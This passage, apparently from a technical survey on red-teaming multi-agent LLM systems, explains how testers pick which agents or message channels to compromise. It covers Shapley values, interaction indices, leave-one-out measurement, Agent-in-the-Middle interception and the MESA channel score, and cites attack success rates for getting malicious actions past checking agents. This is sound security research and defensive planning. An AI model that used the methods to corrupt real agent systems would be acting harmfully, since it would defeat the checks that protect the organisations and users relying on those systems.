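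### Why the ranking can change

The most vulnerable arrangement can also depend on the underlying model. The results of Kavathekar and colleagues for a single Byzantine agent show this. They compared systems with a central orchestrator, systems whose agents take turns in a fixed order, and systems in which each agent decides who goes next:

| Model | Central orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose who is next |
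|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 36% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 50 cases, so a gap of ten points could easily be chance. The reversal between GPT-4o and Llama is too large to be chance. GPT-4o did best when the agents chose which of them went next, while Llama did by far its worst. These are old models, and the exact figures probably do not apply to current ones, but testers should be wary of applying one model's ranking of topologies to another.

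The ranking by position was more stable in the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, perhaps because their agents all did the same job. Kavathekar and colleagues gave their agents different tools and tasks, and their three arrangements differed both in which agents planned the work and in which agents could communicate with each other.

Routing is another reason a graph may not be enough. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) study an attack that works only if the orchestrator sends a particular part of the user's request to the compromised agent. They argue that vulnerability depends on topology, because stars, chains and more complex networks route the parts of a request differently. But two leaves of the same star can receive entirely different work despite their identical positions, so an attacker may be able to use only one of them.

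### Checks that the graph does not show

The Friedkin-Johnsen model suits a group that is trying to agree on one answer. In the bank, however, each checking agent looks at its own evidence, and one agent adopting another's belief is only part of what can go wrong. All six checking agents sit at the same level, each with one coordinator above it, so a tester who looks only at position can do little more than separate the 15 possible pairs into those within one branch and those that span two.

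A ranking by position also stays the same whatever the customer asks for, but which agents matter depends on the task, as with the bank's transaction agent. Xu and colleagues found that only a few agents had much effect in any one task.

Job descriptions are more useful here, because a tester can compare them with the task. In one example from the simulated software company, a malicious request was to remove two security scans from the checks required before an urgent release. Xu and colleagues had compromised the security engineer and the change manager, and neither objected. Four honest agents raised concerns, but the release still went ahead. The reliability engineer, for instance, reported that security checks were missing, and the product manager reported that the request did not match the approved scope.

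Most testers would have thought of the security engineer for this task, but the second agent is harder to choose. Ten specialists in that company review requests before anyone acts on them, and the compliance officer or the quality-assurance engineer would have seemed as reasonable a partner as the change manager. Testers also couldn't have learned from the job descriptions that four objections would be too few to stop the release. Choosing by role can therefore produce a sensible shortlist, but it gives little basis for picking a pair from it.

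### When position is good enough

Position is a reasonable basis for choosing which agents to attack when they do much the same job and failure means that the group adopts a wrong answer, as in debates and panels of reviewers. If the network has a hub, the tester should start there and add at least one leaf to see how much of the damage depends on the hub. If the group is fully connected and its agents are identical, the tester can choose any one agent to represent them all.

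Choosing agents by their position in the network also works as a first pass over a large system when there is no money for measurements, as long as the tester reports it as a first pass. Attacking a few randomly chosen agents as well gives a useful comparison. If those attacks succeed as often as attacks on the hub, using the graph to choose a target was no better than choosing at random.

In a small system with specialised checks, the tester has less need to guess which agents to attack and can choose from test results instead. Testing each of the bank's six checking agents alone on 20 tasks takes 120 runs, and testing all 15 pairs takes another 300.

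The worked example and the experiments start with the attacker already in place, so they measure only criticality. The tester still has to assess exposure separately.

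## Choosing groups of agents by their measured effect

A tester who can do trial runs can choose agents by their measured effect instead of guessing from their job descriptions. Xu and colleagues corrupt different groups of agents on a set of sample tasks and record how often each group gets the malicious action carried out. They then calculate how much each agent adds to an attack and which pairs are unusually effective together. For a new malicious task, they use the figures from similar sample tasks to choose which agents to compromise before writing the attack.

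### Measuring a coalition

Xu and colleagues designed representative malicious scenarios by hand and expanded them into a larger set. Each of their three simulated organisations (the bank, the software company and the sales system) has four workflows with 20 tasks each. They ran the system on these tasks repeatedly, compromising a different coalition each time.

At this stage they did not try to trick any agent. They simply replaced the outputs of the compromised agents with false reports that looked harmless, agreed with each other and served the attack, while all the other agents ran normally. The value of a coalition S is its ASR:

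v(S) = ASR(S).

Because the testers overwrite the outputs directly, every agent is equally easy to corrupt. The measurement therefore captures criticality and leaves out exposure.

Suppose a system has three checking agents, A, B and C, and the tests give these invented results:

| Compromised agents | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.2 |
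| B and C | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

Attacks that corrupt agents A and B together succeed in 80% of runs, while attacks that corrupt only one agent succeed in at most 10%. A tester who corrupted one agent at a time might therefore conclude that the system was fairly safe.

### Each agent's average effect

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its players. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are agents, and the earnings are attack success.

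Imagine that the tester compromises the three agents one after another and notes how much the ASR rises at each step. There are six possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.417** | **0.417** | **0.067** |

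The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.9, the difference between the ASR with all three agents compromised and the ASR with none.

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, so Xu and colleagues use the standard formula, which gives the same answer. For agent i in a system with n attackable agents,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before agent i. For agent A the possible coalitions are the empty one, B alone, C alone, and B with C, so

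φ(A) = ⅓(0.1) + ⅙(0.7) + ⅙(0.2) + ⅓(0.7) = 0.417.

### How much more two agents achieve together

The Shapley values show that A and B matter equally, but not that they need each other. The interaction index measures this. For two agents i and j, it starts from the quantity

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which is zero when the two effects simply add up. The index Iᵢⱼ is a weighted average of this quantity over every coalition S that contains neither agent, with weights |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. Michel Grabisch extended it to groups of more than two in 1997, and Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave it its first axioms in 1999, according to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018).

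For A and B there are two cases, one with C honest and one with C compromised, and each has a weight of one half:

I(AB) = ½(0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0) + ½(0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0) = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

The same calculation gives 0.05 for A with C and 0.05 for B with C. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) explain in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* that a positive index means that two players complement each other, a negative one means that their effects overlap, and zero means that they are independent on average. Because the index is an average, it can hide variation. For example, A and C achieve 0.1 more together than separately while B is honest, but nothing extra once B is compromised too.

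### Carrying the results to a new task

Measuring dozens of coalitions for every new malicious task would be far too expensive, so Xu and colleagues reuse the results from the sample tasks. They convert the task instructions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how similar the new task q is to each sample task r. Each sample task then gets the weight

αᵣ(q) = exp(sim(q, r)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, r′)/τ),

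where the sum covers all the sample tasks r′, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how far the closest matches dominate. The estimates for the new task are weighted averages:

φ̂ᵢ(q) = Σ αᵣ(q) φᵢ(r) and Îᵢⱼ(q) = Σ αᵣ(q) Iᵢⱼ(r).

The temperature can greatly change an agent's estimated value. Suppose a new request at the bank has a similarity of 0.9 to password resets and 0.6 to payment cancellations, and the transactions agent has a Shapley value of 0.02 in resets and 0.40 in cancellations. With τ = 0.1, resets get 95% of the weight and the agent's estimated value is 0.04. With τ = 1, resets get only 57% and the estimate rises to 0.18.

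The method also assumes that tasks with similar instructions depend on the same agents, which is often but not always reasonable. For example, a request to change a customer's phone number reads much like a request to change a mailing address, but a bank could require an extra check for only one of them.

### Picking the group

Xu and colleagues choose the coalition of size k with the highest total of Shapley values and pairwise interactions:

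score(S) = Σ φ̂ᵢ + Σ Îᵢⱼ.

The first sum covers the agents in S and the second covers the pairs among them. With k = 2 in the three-agent example, the scores are:

| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Interaction | Score | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.2 |

The tester would correctly pick A and B. Their score of 1.38 is used to rank them against other pairs and is not a predicted ASR, which cannot exceed 1. The score is this high because the interaction between A and B already raises both of their Shapley values and is then added again.

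Pelegrina and colleagues give a formula that recovers the value of a coalition from its Shapley values and interactions. With three agents and no terms beyond pairs, it reduces to

v(AB) ≈ φ(A) + φ(B) − ½[I(AC) + I(BC)] = 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78.

This is close to the true 0.8, and the small gap comes from the missing three-way term.

Counting the interaction twice can also change the ranking. Suppose instead that attacking A alone succeeds in 10% of runs, B alone in 40% and C alone in none. Attacking A and B together succeeds in 50%, each of the other pairs in 40%, and all three in 80%. The score is then 0.70 for A and C but 0.65 for A and B, so the tester would pick A and C even though their ASR is 40%, compared with 50% for A and B.

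The averages also include coalitions that the attacker could never form. With six attackable agents, as in the bank, a Shapley value gives one sixth of its weight to each size of S from zero to five. An attacker with k = 2 can only add an agent to an empty coalition or to a single compromised agent, and these two sizes get a third of the weight. Attacks on three or more agents get the other two thirds, and they get four fifths of the weight in the interaction index.

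A simpler rule would be to choose the pair with the highest measured ASR on similar sample tasks, since the bank tests already cover every pair. None of the earlier attacks that Xu and colleagues compared with their own chose agents this way, so the comparison does not show how much the Shapley calculation adds.

### What the measurements showed

In any one workflow, most agents had Shapley values near zero, and only a few pairs of agents had strong positive interactions. Both the important agents and these pairs changed with the task.

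Two important agents do not always make a strong pair. In a malicious task that would have leaked the personal data of the software company's customers, Xu and colleagues found high Shapley values for both the data engineer, who checks data pipelines and where their output goes, and the site reliability engineer, who monitors system health. But the interaction between the two was weak. Some other pairs of important agents had negative interactions, perhaps because their false reports conflicted.

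A pair of agents with a weak interaction can still be a good target. If each agent succeeded alone in 40% of runs and the two together in 80%, their interaction would be zero, but the pair would still be very dangerous. However, Xu and colleagues designed their tasks to need several compromised agents, so neither engineer is likely to succeed often alone. The engineers' high values probably come from working with other partners, and a tester who paired the two most important agents might miss those combinations.

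### Why changing one agent at a time can fail

In leave-one-out measurement, the tester changes or removes one agent at a time, leaves the others as they are, and sees how much the result changes. For n agents, this takes n + 1 configurations, including the unchanged system, instead of 2ⁿ. In the three-agent example, it gives 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and zero for C.

Leave-one-out undervalues agents that can stand in for each other. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an extreme case in which three agents produce the same perfect answer, and any one of them is enough to earn the full 14 points. Removing one agent doesn't lower the score, so leave-one-out gives each of them zero. The Shapley value gives each 14/3, or about 4.7 points, because the first agent in any order adds all 14 points and each agent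 comes first in a third of the orders.

Suppose that either of two checks in a bank can block a fraudulent reset. If the tester compromises only one, the other still blocks the reset and the ASR is zero, but compromising both raises the ASR to 1. Leave-one-out gives each check a score of zero, while each has a Shapley value of 0.5 and their interaction is 1. Organisations that separate duties often duplicate checks like this on purpose, so leave-one-out is least reliable in the systems with the most careful checks.

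Jiang and colleagues also measured the problem on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the team was scored on their combined answers. They compared the leave-one-out ranking of the agents with the exact Shapley ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders match. The correlation was 0.575 with three agents and 0.443 with four. It fell to zero when they gave every agent an identical twin.

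*Agents that Matter* reports more favourable results for leave-one-out. Across four benchmarks, its rankings had an average rank correlation with Shapley values of between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how the researchers changed the agents, and it used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens. When the researchers then changed the top-ranked agents, the choice of ranking made little difference.

The agreement was more stable in teams with one essential agent, such as an orchestrator or the only agent that writes code. Removing that agent breaks the system, so leave-one-out finds it immediately. *Agent That Matters*, a paper with almost the same title, reports a similar result for MetaGPT, a simulated software company where the product manager is a "veto player". But on WorkBench, a set of office tasks where two of the five agents had the same role, the correlation with Shapley values fell to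 between 0.10 and 0.50.

These studies measured useful work, not attacks. In an attack, the closest equivalent of an essential agent is one whose corruption alone is enough to cause the harm. Leave-one-out is a good first way to look for such an agent, but if it finds none, the tester still has to try groups.

### Systems too large to test completely

Xu and colleagues could calculate exact values for the bank because they had tested all 64 of its coalitions. They also used 64 coalitions for each of the two larger systems, but there these were only a sample. It covered coalitions of up to three agents and a few larger ones. They estimated each Shapley value with

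φ̂ᵢ = Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / Σ w(S).

Here w(S) is the same factorial weight as in the full formula. Both sums cover only the coalitions that the testers ran with and without agent i. Dividing by the total weight makes up for the missing terms. The interaction estimate works the same way but needs four results for each term: S alone, S with each of the two agents separately, and S with both.

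If the tester in the three-agent example never ran all three agents together, the estimate for A would be

[⅓(0.1) + ⅙(0.7) + ⅙(0.2)] / (⅓ + ⅙ + ⅙) = 0.275,

well below the true 0.417. The estimated interaction between A and B would be 0.6 instead of 0.55. A and B would still rank first, but the example has a large gap between the best pair and the others.

Xu and colleagues describe the estimator as consistent, meaning its estimates approach the true value as the sample grows. For a large system, 64 coalitions is still a small sample. The ten specialists that check requests at the software company could form 1,024 coalitions, 176 of them with three members or fewer.

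Pelegrina and colleagues give another way to see the difficulty. Even if no interactions beyond pairs exist, it takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers to describe all the Shapley values and interactions:

| Attackable agents | All coalitions | Values and pairwise interactions | With three-way interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 21 | 41 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 55 | 175 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 210 | 1,350 |

Results from 64 coalitions can't determine 210 separate numbers. They could barely determine 55, with almost no extra results to average out noise.

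Interactions are also harder to estimate than the values of single agents. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) analyses a scheme that samples every coalition size equally often. For n agents, the upper limit on the variance of the estimates grows roughly with log n for single agents and with n for pairs. With 20 agents, the limit is about 7.6 times higher for a pair, so the tester would need about 7.6 times as many coalitions for the same guarantee. This figure does not apply directly to the results of Xu and colleagues, who favour small coalitions, but it suggests that the interactions are the less reliable part of the score.

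*SVARM-IQ* (2024) is another sampling method for this problem. It works within a fixed number of coalition tests and divides the coalitions into groups to get better estimates of the interactions.

Each measured ASR is also uncertain. If a coalition's true ASR on a workflow is 50%, an estimate from 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Scoring can add noise. When Jiang and colleagues had a language model grade the same answers three times, the grades disagreed on 5% of the criteria for the full team and 22% for at least one smaller group. Xu and colleagues check records for a malicious action, which is probably less ambiguous than grading medical advice.

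### How the tester changes an agent

The Shapley values depend on how the tester simulates a compromised agent. Xu and colleagues overwrite the agent's outputs when measuring a coalition's effect, but in the later attack they have to manipulate the agent itself. An agent that resists manipulation can therefore have a high Shapley value and still be a poor target.

*Agents that Matter* tested how much the type of change affects the ranking. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the researchers scored how evenly importance was spread across agents, from 0 (one agent has all of it) to 1 (all agents are equal). In teams with a central orchestrator, the score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they only replaced the agents' language models. In decentralised teams, removal gave the higher score, 0.71 compared with 0.47 for replacement. A result such as "importance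 is concentrated in a few agents" may therefore depend on the type of change as well as on the system.

The study also tested a shortcut in which a language model read the records and predicted what would happen without a given agent. On PlanCraft, its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the real team failed. Testers therefore have to run the system to measure a coalition's effect.

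How well an agent's estimated contribution predicts the damage from corrupting it also depends on the strength of the corruption. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues estimated each agent's contribution from an ordinary run, then planted false information in one agent at a time and recorded how far the team's score fell. The estimates correlated more strongly with the damage from medium and strong corruption (0.87) than with the damage from weak corruption (0.61).

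In a chain of five agents, the last two added little new information, so their estimated contributions were low, but strongly corrupting either one caused a very large fall in the score. These agents were close to the final output and could rewrite what the earlier ones had done. Developers sometimes calculate contribution scores to decide which agents to improve, and a tester who reused those scores to choose targets could miss agents like these.

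The definition of failure also affects Shapley values. *Agents that Matter* found that, in a simulated medical team, the ranking of agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by effect on ethical reasoning. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement.

The sample of tasks has a similar effect. If the bank's transactions agent had a Shapley value of 0.40 in payment tasks and zero in three other workflows, its average across the four would be 0.10. A sample without payment tasks would give it a value of zero, and the tester might drop it from the list.

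### Attacks that need three agents

The score used by Xu and colleagues has no separate term for effects that appear only when three agents fail together. Its Shapley values and pairwise interactions still capture part of such an effect, which can be misleading.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 70% of runs when the tester compromises agents P, Q and R together, but compromising only one or two of them never works. Compromising agents D and E together succeeds in 30% of runs, and compromising either one alone never works. If the tester compromises all five, the attack succeeds in 100% of runs, the sum of the two rates.

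| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Interaction | Score | True ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0 |
| D and E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

With k = 2, a tester who followed the score would compromise P and Q and never see the attack succeed. With k = 3, the tester would correctly choose P, Q and R. The tester can avoid the mistake by checking the chosen pair's measured ASR on the sample tasks, if the sample includes that pair.

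Pelegrina and colleagues note that models limited to interactions within pairs or triples have often given satisfactory results, and that higher-order interactions barely appear in some explanations of individual machine-learning predictions. There is less reason to expect higher-order interactions to be negligible in an organisation where several branches must each approve an action, since an attack may then need one corrupted agent in every branch.

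### What the measurements cost

Shapley values take a lot of computation because the system has to be rerun. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) uses them for defence, to decide how much to trust each agent's answer. If the agents work separately, the same answers can be combined in different ways without running the agents again. Once the agents communicate, changing one can change what all the others write, so each group of agents needs a new run. Ebrahimi and colleagues considered this impractical and had a language model judge the agents' contributions instead.

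Testing 64 coalitions on 80 tasks took Xu and colleagues 5,120 runs per organisation, or 15,360 for all three, before the attack stage began. Their published comparison of compute use leaves out these runs and counts only the attack stage, which averaged 1.48 system runs per malicious case in the bank. Spreading the bank's 5,120 earlier runs over its 200 malicious cases (ten kinds of task with 20 cases each) adds 25.6 runs per case, for a total of about 27.

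Reusing the values for many more tasks reduces the tester's work per attack. But a new language model, a new agent or a change in who reports to whom could make the old values unreliable, and the tester would have to measure at least some coalitions again.

With a budget of two agents, testing every pair directly may be the better choice. Testing the bank's 15 pairs on the same 80 tasks would take 1,200 runs, less than a quarter of the full measurement, and would give each pair's ASR without any calculation. Ten attackable agents form 45 pairs, which would take 3,600 runs. With 20 agents, testing every pair would take 15,200 runs, so sampling coalitions becomes more attractive, although 64 coalitions would give only a rough estimate in a system of that size.

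## Choosing which message channels to perturb

A Shapley value rates an agent as a whole, but some of an agent's messages can matter much more than others. The bank's verification coordinator has four outgoing channels. Three carry requests to the identity, transactions and activity agents, and the fourth carries the branch's verdict to the main orchestrator. If a tester compromises the coordinator and a fraudulent reset goes through, the tester can find out which messages caused it by altering one channel at a time. The bank may then find that the verdict alone was enough, in which case the orchestrator should also see the specialists' own reports.

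Some of an agent's messages may also be redundant. Li and colleagues simulated a returns desk for *MESA*. If its agents were fully connected, the database agent would send the purchase date to all four others. The supervisor may need the date to decide on a refund, but the customer-facing agent can ask the customer for it.

### Intercepting the messages to one agent

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, ran an early test of message interception, which they called Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM). A separate language model read every message sent to one victim agent and gave the victim instructions tailored to the conversation. The attack didn't change any agent's profile or abilities. By default, the victim was the second agent in a chain or a fully connected group. In a tree, where agents report to parents above them, it was one of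 the agents at the bottom.

The attack had one of two goals: to make the system refuse the task, or to make it produce a particular wrong output. With GPT-4o agents, it succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every main setting. The researchers then moved the interception to a different agent. These are their results for biology questions, using the AutoGen framework:

| Group | Victim | Wrong output | Refusal |
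|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | An agent at the bottom | 40.7% | 93.7% |
| Tree | Its parent | 67.4% | 97.3% |
| Fully connected | Second speaker | 43.9% | 94.9% |
| Fully connected | Third speaker | 95.3% | 95.8% |

The victim's position mattered a lot for the harder goal and hardly at all for the easier one. In the fully connected group, all three agents have the same place in the graph, so a tester who looked only at the graph would have seen no difference between the two victims. The jump from 43.9% to 95.3% must come from the speaking order, probably because fewer agents were left to object after the third had spoken.

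The wording of the messages mattered about as much as the position. When the second speaker was the victim, the least persuasive of three versions produced the wrong output in 13.6% of cases and the most persuasive in 43.9%. A fair comparison between channels therefore has to use equally persuasive false messages.

He, Lin and colleagues also tried AiTM on ChatDev, a simulated software company. Intercepting messages to the chief executive or the chief product officer never worked, while intercepting those to the programmer worked in 60% to 69% of cases. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase of work, and only the programmer and the chief technology officer take part in writing code. Testing only the most senior agent would have missed the vulnerability.

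AiTM intercepts every message the victim receives, so it doesn't isolate a single channel. In a fully connected group of three agents, it intercepts two channels at once. The researchers also chose the victims by hand.

### What the graph shows about a channel

Li and colleagues built MESA to rank individual channels before anyone has attacked them. It uses six measures from the communication graph and two from test runs without an attack. The graph measures are:

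| Measure | Definition | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | Share of the shortest routes between agents that use the channel | Raises it |
| Information bottleneck | 1 − 1/(length of the shortest detour), or 1 if there is no detour | Raises it |
| Bridge | 1 if there is no detour, otherwise 0 | Raises it |
| Endpoint centrality | Number of channels to and from the busier of the two agents | Lowers it |
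| Source out-degree | Number of channels leaving the sender | Lowers it |
| Target in-degree | Number of channels reaching the receiver | Lowers it |

Li and colleagues divide the last three by the number of other agents, which doesn't affect the ranking within one system.

A channel scores high if a lot of information has to pass through it and there is no easy way around it. For example, the bottleneck value is 0.5 if the shortest detour takes two steps and 0.75 if it takes four. Extra connections at either end lower the score because they give agents more chances to compare the messages they receive.

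These measures take very little computation, but they may not separate the channels at all in a highly symmetrical graph. For example, in a hub with four workers, all eight channels have the same betweenness, none has an alternative route, and each has the hub at one end. The well-connected hub lowers each channel's score and the poorly connected worker raises it, whichever one is sending, so the two effects cancel and all eight channels tie.

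### Removing a channel and blanking its messages

The other two measures, or probes, show how much the system relies on a channel in ordinary work:

removal effect = normal accuracy − accuracy without the channel

blanking effect = normal accuracy − accuracy when the channel carries only uninformative messages

Removing a channel can have a large effect even when blanking its messages has a small one, if the receiver mainly needs a signal to start work. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) showed that an absent message and an empty one can have different effects. An executor agent had to choose one action, sometimes after a recommendation from a coordinator. It broke the rules in 21.4% of cases when it received the recommendation, 5.0% when it received a neutral message in the same format, and 1.0% when it received no message. Zhu built the tasks to measure this effect, so the rates are weak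 evidence of how often real systems break rules.

Neither probe uses false information, which is a weakness if the attacker plans to lie. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the message that carries a worker's evidence to the agents that check it and decide. In shopping tasks, falsified evidence led to failure in 99.6% of runs and incomplete evidence in 53.0%. In software repair, falsified evidence led to failure in 3.1% of runs, while incomplete evidence did so in every run. A channel may therefore seem harmless when a tester blanks it but be dangerous when it carries false information, and the reverse is possible.

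Li and colleagues tried three more measures and dropped them:

- **Non-recoverability** was meant to show whether the receiver could find the same information elsewhere. In practice, it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had.
- **Response sensitivity** is how much the receiver's next reply changes when the message is blank. It added only 0.3 percentage points to the share of successful attacks that the ranking caught.
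- **Consequence proximity** is how close the receiver is to an agent that makes the decision or acts on it. Adding it lowered that share by 4.4 points.

By comparison, the removal probe added 14.3 points to the graph measures, and the blanking probe added 19.4. The proximity result is surprising because attacking close to the final decision seems natural, and AiTM did better against parents and late speakers. The test shows only that proximity added nothing useful to the other measures, so it may still matter on its own.

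### Ranking four channels by hand

The eight measures use different scales, so Li and colleagues convert each into ranks between 0 and 1 within one system. Tied channels share the average of their ranks. The bridge measure stays at 0 or 1. For the three measures that lower the score, they subtract the rank from 1, so that a higher number always means more risk. The final score is the plain average:

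MESA(e) = ⅛ Σ r̃(e),

where r̃(e) is channel e's adjusted rank on one measure and the sum covers all eight.

Suppose the five agents of the returns desk work in a chain, in which the customer-facing agent passes its work to the database agent, then policy, supervisor and transaction. There are ten possible routes from an earlier agent to a later one. Four use the first channel, six use each of the two middle ones, and four use the last. The other five graph measures are the same for every channel. The probe results below are invented, in percentage points of lost accuracy:

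| Channel | Routes | Removal effect | Blanking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing → database | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Database → policy | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Policy → supervisor | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| Supervisor → transaction | 4 | 50 | 15 |

With four channels and no ties, the ranks are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Here, the two channels tied for lowest betweenness each get 0.17, and the two tied for highest each get 0.83. Every channel is a bridge, which adds 1. The four other measures that are the same for every channel add 0.5 each, so these five measures give every channel a total of 3.

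| Channel | Betweenness | Removal | Blanking | Constant measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database → policy | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Policy → supervisor | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Supervisor → transaction | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Customer-facing → database | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |

A tester with time for only one channel would alter the database agent's message to the policy agent. The next two channels are close. The supervisor's message to the transaction agent would rank second based on the two probes alone, but including betweenness moves it to third.

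Converting results to ranks also discards their size. Removing the supervisor's channel causes a 50-point drop, but it would get the same rank if the drop were 31 points. Ranking protects the score from one extreme measurement, but it also hides the fact that one channel is far more important than the rest.

Small samples are also a problem, because many channels may get the same score. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a removal probe too, but they also measure how much the answers vary across five runs of each version of the system. A channel scores higher if removing it makes the answers less consistent, even when accuracy stays the same.

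### How many successful attacks the ranking catches

The *MESA* experiments covered eight topologies: the six named ones and two random graphs of seven agents. Besides the returns desk, they tested a software team working on 50 programming problems and a debate among identical agents over 75 questions in mathematics and common sense. The agents used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each of the main tests, the researchers altered one channel.

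The average attack success rate per channel at the returns desk ranged from about 10% in the mesh to 35% in the chain. Successful attacks were concentrated in a few channels within each topology, and the most vulnerable 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successes.

That figure comes from sorting the channels after seeing the attack results, which exaggerates the concentration somewhat. If ten channels all had a true ASR of 20% and the tester tried each on 20 tasks, the two with the most successes would account for roughly 30% of all successes by luck alone. The measured 59% is well above that, so most of the concentration is probably real.

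To test the ranking itself, Li and colleagues ran the probes on half of the tasks and the attacks on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured coverage, the share of all successful attacks that entered through the selected channels:

| How the channels were chosen | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph measures only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| All eight measures | 33.9% | 42.9% |
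| With hindsight | 39.6% | – |

At the 10% budget, MESA closed about three quarters of the gap between choosing channels at random and choosing them with hindsight. The graph measures alone barely beat random choice, so they are little help to a tester who can't run the probes.

A random 10% of channels should catch about 10% of the attacks. The researchers rounded each budget up to a whole channel, which probably explains the higher figure. In the chain, one channel is a quarter of the total. Across the five topologies in this comparison, a "10%" budget covers about 16% of the channels on average, and a "20%" budget about 22%. Both budgets cover one channel in the chain and the ring, so all the extra coverage at 20% comes from the hub, hierarchy and hybrid.

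The ranking results also cover only three of the experiment's five models and five of its eight topologies, excluding the mesh and the random graphs. All of them come from a single workflow with 20 tasks. But the ranking held up when Li and colleagues rebuilt the returns desk in LangGraph, a widely used framework. Scores from the original system had a rank correlation with the LangGraph attack results of 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for another.

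#### Learning the weights

Six of the eight measures come from the graph, which did poorly on its own, so Li and colleagues also tried learning the weights instead of setting them equal. They fitted the weights to attack results from some systems and tested them on a topology they had left out. On a measure that summarises coverage over all budgets, equal weights scored 0.650 and learned weights scored 0.630 (95% confidence interval 0.585 to 0.672). The difference is too small to show that equal weights are better, but the learned weights brought no benefit and need attack data.

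Learned weights on the two probes alone scored 0.641. A tester could probably leave out the graph measures and lose very little.

#### What the probes cost

For a hub with eight channels and 20 tasks, the probes take 340 runs: 20 normal, 160 with a channel removed and 160 with a channel blanked. Attacking every channel on every task takes 180, including the same 20 normal runs. A tester who has one attack in mind and plans to alter one channel at a time therefore needs fewer runs to try every channel than to rank them first.

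Ranking makes more sense when the tester can run the probes on a small sample of tasks or reuse the results for many attacks. It also helps a defender who must decide where to place monitors before seeing any attack, which was the main purpose of MESA. The score measures only criticality, not exposure.

### When agents share the same information

In the debate experiments, the average ASR never rose above about 7% in any topology. All the agents had the same question, so each could weigh a false message against what it worked out for itself. But at the returns desk, only the database agent could read the purchase records, so the supervisor had no other source if that agent's message was false.

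Debaters also check each other more. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) found that criticism and verification of earlier messages appeared in up to 50% of replies in debate systems, compared with under 5% in other designs, where agents mostly passed on what they had received.

If few attacks succeed on any channel, ranking the channels helps little. The software engineering result is harder to interpret. All five agents had the same specification, and MESA covered only 1.2 percentage points more successful attacks than random choice, but choosing with hindsight did much better than either. Some of that advantage is luck, as with the ten equally vulnerable channels, but MESA may also have missed important channels. Shared information therefore doesn't prove that every channel is equally safe. Channels in the two random graphs, which have many alternative routes, were also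 hard to rank, with an average correlation of only 0.19 between the scores and the attack results.

#### Having a second route

A second route protects a system only if it carries information that the attacker hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues compared a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker with a version that added a direct channel from the worker to the decision-maker. Across all the communication faults they tested, the chain completed 3.3% of tasks, while the version with the extra channel completed 53.0%.

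Nearly all of the benefit of the extra channel from the worker to the decision-maker came in cases where the fault occurred after the worker had gathered its evidence. When the worker's message to the verifier was lost, the extra channel raised the success rate by 66.5 points, because the decision-maker still received the evidence directly. When the request to the worker was lost, the channel changed the success rate by at most half a point, because the worker had no evidence to send by either route.

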